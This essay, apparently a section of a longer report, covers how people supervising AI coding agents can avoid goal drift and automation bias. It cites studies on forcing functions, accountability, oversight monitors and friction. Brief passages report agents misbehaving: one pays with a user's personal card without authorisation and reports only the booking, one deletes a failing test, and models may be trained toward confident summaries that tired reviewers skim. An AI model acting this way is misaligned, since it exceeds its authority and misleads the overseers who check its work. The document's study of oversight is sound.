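The gym developer counts lost places only after she has spent her day on other things. Catching a change of goal before the work starts wastes less effort, so the earliest remedies may be the most useful. There is experimental evidence that some remedies make people check a machine's advice or help an agent build what its client wanted. None of those experiments measured human goal drift, so only argument still supports using any of the remedies against it.

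### Before starting

The simplest remedy is a short note with an aim, a reason and a stopping condition. The developer might have written: "Find out why members lose their places and fix it, because they are complaining. Stop when a week passes without a lost place." At eleven, when she was offered a dashboard, she could have compared the offer with that note. The note would also have given her something to apply the endorsement test to.

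In the earlier example of 100 possible tasks, an operator who forgets about review starts 20 tasks too many and loses 190 minutes. If a note takes two minutes, writing one for each of the 95 tasks that look attractive also takes 190 minutes, so notes that only stop the 20 bad tasks save no time overall. Notes are worth writing when time is short and they help the operator rank tasks. With 1,600 minutes available, an operator who writes 95 notes and then does the best 56 tasks ends up 678 minutes ahead of one who picks at random. This is the best case, since writing a note doesn't guarantee a good ranking.

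Support for written aims comes mainly from practitioners. Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, recommends a brief with clear acceptance criteria, because a vague brief means the operator has to keep returning to the task. Before he starts any agents, he also decides how long the session will last. For a two-hour session with three agents, he gives each one a task it can finish in that time and he can review in half an hour.

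There is experimental evidence that agents can help by asking questions before they start. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 tasks from real freelance jobs on Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. Every task began with an incomplete request. The agent could question another AI model that played the client and knew the full requirements, but then had to build the software without further help.

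Two models also did the tasks under two other conditions, one without asking questions and one with the full requirements from the start. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without questions, 49% with them and 75% with the full requirements. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions therefore closed between half and two-thirds of the gap between the other two conditions.

But the simulated client always had an answer ready, while the coffee company's manager couldn't have said whether to count paused customers until he looked up how many of them came back. The researchers also told the agents to ask about details such as inputs and outputs, not about whether the software was worth building. An operator could tell an agent to ask, "What will you do with the result?" The manager would probably have replied that he wanted to phone people, and the agent would have known to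 include their names.

Questions also take up the operator's time. According to *Asking What Matters* (2026), agents' results often stopped improving or got worse as they asked more. A model trained to ask only relevant, answerable questions matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The users in this study were also simulated, so they never got tired of answering.

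### A limit on unfinished work

An operator can also limit how much work is unfinished at once. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, shows what happens without a limit. In a queue that is not steadily growing, the average number of items waiting, L, equals the average number dealt with per hour, λ, times the average wait in hours, W:

L = λ × W

If 12 outputs are waiting and the operator reviews 4 an hour, the average wait is 12 / 4 = 3 hours. If the operator starts more tasks and keeps 18 outputs waiting, the wait rises to 4.5 hours, but the operator still reviews only 4 an hour. Keeping only 4 outputs waiting would cut the wait to 1 hour without reducing the amount of work finished, as long as there is always something to review.

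If agents finish 5 outputs an hour and the operator reviews 4, the queue keeps growing, by 8 outputs in each eight-hour day. The operator then has to stop starting tasks, review less of each output or discard some.

A shorter wait should help operators keep track of their goals, because they are more likely to remember why they wanted something after one hour than after three. A limit also makes the operator finish or drop one task before starting another. It leaves some agents idle, which costs almost nothing, but it can delay an urgent task.

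Running fewer agents at once leaves more time to supervise each one, but the claim that this helps people keep to their goals rests only on argument. Osmani, a developer, usually stops at three or four agents. In his own experience, three well-supervised agents produce more usable code than six half-supervised ones. He suggests starting with one fewer than feels right.

The gym developer ran only three agents, so a limit on purposes would have helped her more. If she had allowed herself only one purpose, she would have had to resolve or deliberately abandon the complaint before accepting the dashboard. But she would also have had to postpone the software library updates, which were useful and needed little thought, so a sensible limit might exempt routine maintenance.

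### Fewer interruptions during the work

An operator can reduce permission prompts by limiting the harm the agent can do, recording its actions and making its changes reversible. The gym developer could give her agent a copy of the bookings and an account that can't message members. She could also log its actions and save versions to restore if needed. She could then review one set of changes instead of approving 40 commands.

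These safeguards take time to set up, and they can hide problems. For example, an agent that can't send real emails won't discover that mail providers would mark its emails as spam. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more freedom showed no sign of using more safeguards, so operators probably won't add them unless the tools make it easy.

Operators also find it hard to foresee every limit they need to set. In *SPEAR*, Long and Chilton (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent uses the user's personal card and reports only that it has booked the flight. The user had authorised the booking but not the choice of card. They conclude that an agent should decide whether to act, ask or pause by considering what the user has authorised as well as how uncertain the task is.

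Another AI model can review an agent's work and pass only suspicious cases to a person. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which this raised the detection rate by about 15%, with a 1% false alarm rate. This is good evidence for having people review only selected cases, though the operator still has to judge new aims and irreversible steps.

### Redesigning agents around the people who oversee them

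*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (August 2026), argues that current agents make oversight worse by giving operators too much to follow and too little practice at the underlying work.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training may reinforce this. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate models. A tired operator may approve a plan because its summary sounds confident. If the developer counts that approval as a success, later models may produce more confident summaries that are easier to skim, and operators may then check even less. The risk is plausible, but the paper does not measure it. It should be smaller where developers train models on tests that a tired person can't influence.

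The paper proposes changes both to the agents and to the organisations that use them.

| Area | Example | Who would introduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | The operator records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation | Developers |
| Requests | The agent presents a finished unit of work for review all at once | Developers |
| Monitoring | Planted errors show whether the operator still notices faults | Developers and employers |
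| Training | Operators regularly do the task without AI | Employers |
| Scheduling | Operators take breaks, change tasks and share long shifts | Employers |
| Roles | Reviewers have no output targets and gain nothing by approving | Employers |

Some of these proposals are expensive. Doing tasks by hand takes paid hours, and a separate reviewer requires a second person, whom someone working alone doesn't have. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is a form of surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Monitoring is also subject to Goodhart's law. If an employer treats short reviews as a sign of inattention, an operator can leave the review open without reading it.

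Earlier research supports several of the individual proposals, but nobody has tested the whole programme on people who run agents. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues caught more planted faults in the second half than in the first.

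### Accountability

Telling people that they will have to justify their decisions can make them check more carefully. In a 2000 follow-up to their flight-simulator study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These students showed less automation bias.

In *Automation bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors. Pilots may already feel responsible for the aircraft, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. Careful pilots may also be more likely to say they feel accountable, so the feeling may not have made them careful.

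In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to identify targets in a simulated combat task with the help of an automated aid. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but accountability removed the difference. Accountability seems to help some people, particularly those who would not otherwise feel responsible.

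Operators could explain to a colleague once a week why they started each large task. Shopify's head of engineering did something similar when he asked the heaviest token users what they were building. The conversation takes little time, but people who expect blame may start only safe projects that are easy to defend.

### Training with failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether people check automation more after seeing it fail. In the study, 23 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail during training, when it missed two of ten faults.

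In the main session, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only been warned that the aid could fail, 80% didn't notice, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the rate fell to 22% among the warned students and stayed at 18% among the others. Most of the warned students had apparently learned from their first mistake. Training is therefore most useful when the first mistake would do serious damage, such as an agent deleting a company's customer records.

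But the training did not help students reject wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave one, about three-quarters of the students followed it, in roughly equal numbers in both groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, by contrast, students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely for missed alarms.

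*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The spacecraft experiment fits this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", because training greatly reduced one kind of error but left another unchanged. The experiment had only 23 students, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Operators who have seen an agent delete a failing test may therefore check tests more carefully without getting better at questioning whether the work is useful. A course on goal drift would need its own exercises. The trainer could give people a real aim, have an agent suggest attractive but irrelevant additions, and show them afterwards which ones they accepted.

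### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes someone think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

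Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants had to ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer before seeing it. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to replace.

| Result | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
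| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped people resist bad advice, although people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because people also rejected some good advice. Forcing therefore seems most useful where a wrong suggestion does far more harm than a right one does good.

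Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer first is better than waiting 30 seconds. People who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. The forcing designs also seemed to give the most help to people who enjoy thinking hard, who may need it least.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to work with agents. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before the final review, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

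People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who considered changes to the plan, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the ranking of the four groups on accuracy reversed, with people who examined assumptions last. In the adjusted analysis, tasks with errors also appear easier, although people did worse on them. The analysis may have swapped right and wrong answers. Until someone resolves this, the study offers little support for asking questions about assumptions.

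It is also unclear when to interrupt people. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a forcing step when a programmer is about to accept code, particularly if they are working fast towards something they already have in mind. This timing is based on a study of 20 programmers using an AI that suggested pieces of code, and nobody has tested it on the much larger changes that agents make.

A forcing step for goals could be very short. The gym developer could write down what she would do next before opening an agent's list of next steps. She would probably have written "check whether members get their places", and would then have had to weigh the text reminders against that.

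### Checking afterwards

In November 2026, Storey described Cognitive Tours, a prototype she built to help developers recover the aims and decisions behind a project. Developers place waypoints on a map, such as a goal, a design decision, a piece of code or an open question, and label the links between them. A tour is a route through some of these waypoints, with comments on why each one matters. At the coffee company, a tour might lead from the manager's wish to phone customers, through the decision to count pauses, to the code that calculates the loss rate.

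AI tools compare the map with the project's files and recent changes. They flag outdated descriptions and suggest decisions worth recording, then prompt the developer to explain what they decided, why, and what else they considered. The tools never change the map themselves. They write a draft only if the developer asks, and only after prompting the developer to try first. Storey expects people to understand a project better when they explain it in their own words.

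Storey and colleagues built tours for programmers about twenty years ago, but the work of maintaining them as the software changed hindered adoption. AI can now do some of that work. Storey used the new tool for six months while developing it, and found that recording decisions was tedious but helped her resume work weeks later. She presents the tool as a design proposal and has yet to test whether it reduces cognitive or intent debt. Tours can go out of date or leave out important steps. People can use a tour to see that work has departed from its purpose only if somebody recorded that purpose.

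Measures of use and outcome check more directly whether work serves its purpose. A company that removes a token leaderboard still needs a way to tell whether the work was worthwhile. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping output targets and rewarding good oversight instead. When finishing each new tool, an operator could also set a date to check whether anyone has used it and whether it changed a decision. If nobody has opened the error dashboard after a month, the developer can delete it.

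Outcome measures take longer and can mislead. If the gyms usually lose ten places a month and lose seven after a repair, the difference may easily be chance. Staff can also improve the figure by recording fewer complaints. Company data show that output can rise much faster than the number of finished projects. That is a good reason not to rely on volume, but it doesn't show that better measures would change what operators choose to do.

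### Is friction a waste of cheap labour?

All these remedies slow work down, but they can save some of the operator's time, which is scarcer than the agent's. Suppose it takes two minutes to ask whether a task is worth starting, and 20 minutes to direct and review a task. Asking breaks even on the operator's time if it prevents one task in ten. If it prevents only one in fifty, it takes more time than it saves, and is worthwhile only if some of the tasks it stops would have done harm.

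A more serious problem is that people may switch the friction off. Many Claude Code users have turned off permission prompts, and people in the meal experiment preferred systems that let them make more mistakes. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports a survey by the software company JumpCloud in which the share of organisations requiring human review of high-risk AI actions fell from 40% to 25% in six months. The share allowing such actions without any human involvement rose from 11% to 26%. JumpCloud sells tools for controlling IT systems, so it has an interest in these figures. Some organisations may also have replaced human review with better safeguards.

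These findings are a good argument against frequent interruptions, but not against all friction. People are more likely to tolerate one question at the start of a task than forty during it. Restricting an agent to a copy of the data doesn't interrupt anyone, so its operator has less reason to lift the restriction. Scheduled breaks and a colleague's weekly questions also don't depend on a tired operator deciding to be careful.

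### Matching friction to the task

How much friction to add to a task depends on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone can undo it. Suppose the gym developer wants an agent to try three layouts for the timetable page on a test site. Each layout has a one-in-five chance of a fault and takes five minutes to replace, so the average loss is one minute per layout, which is less than the two minutes a check would take.

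She also wants an agent to cancel duplicate bookings and email the members affected. The agent is much more reliable at this, with a one-in-fifty chance of a serious mistake. But if it cancels genuine bookings, staff and members will spend 40 hours sorting them out, so the average loss is 48 minutes. A 15-minute check that catches three-quarters of such mistakes saves 36 minutes on average. This task deserves more checking, even though the agent is more reliable at it, because the mistakes are much worse.

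| Stage | Timetable layouts | Duplicate bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Before | She writes one sentence about what the page is for | She defines a duplicate and says when to stop |
| During | The agent changes the test site freely | The agent lists bookings but can't cancel them |
| Approval | She looks at the layouts and picks one | She checks unusual cases and the email before allowing anything |
| Afterwards | She deletes the layouts she didn't use | She follows complaints for a week |

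Reversibility is a poor guide to whether a task is worth doing. The developer can delete the text reminders in a few minutes, but she can't get back the afternoon she spent on them. A rule based only on reversibility would have let her build them without further checks. Any new purpose therefore needs its own check, even if the result is easy to undo, and the check should be stricter when the work will take longer or delay something more important. For the reminders, it would have been enough to ask how they would help members get the places they had booked.
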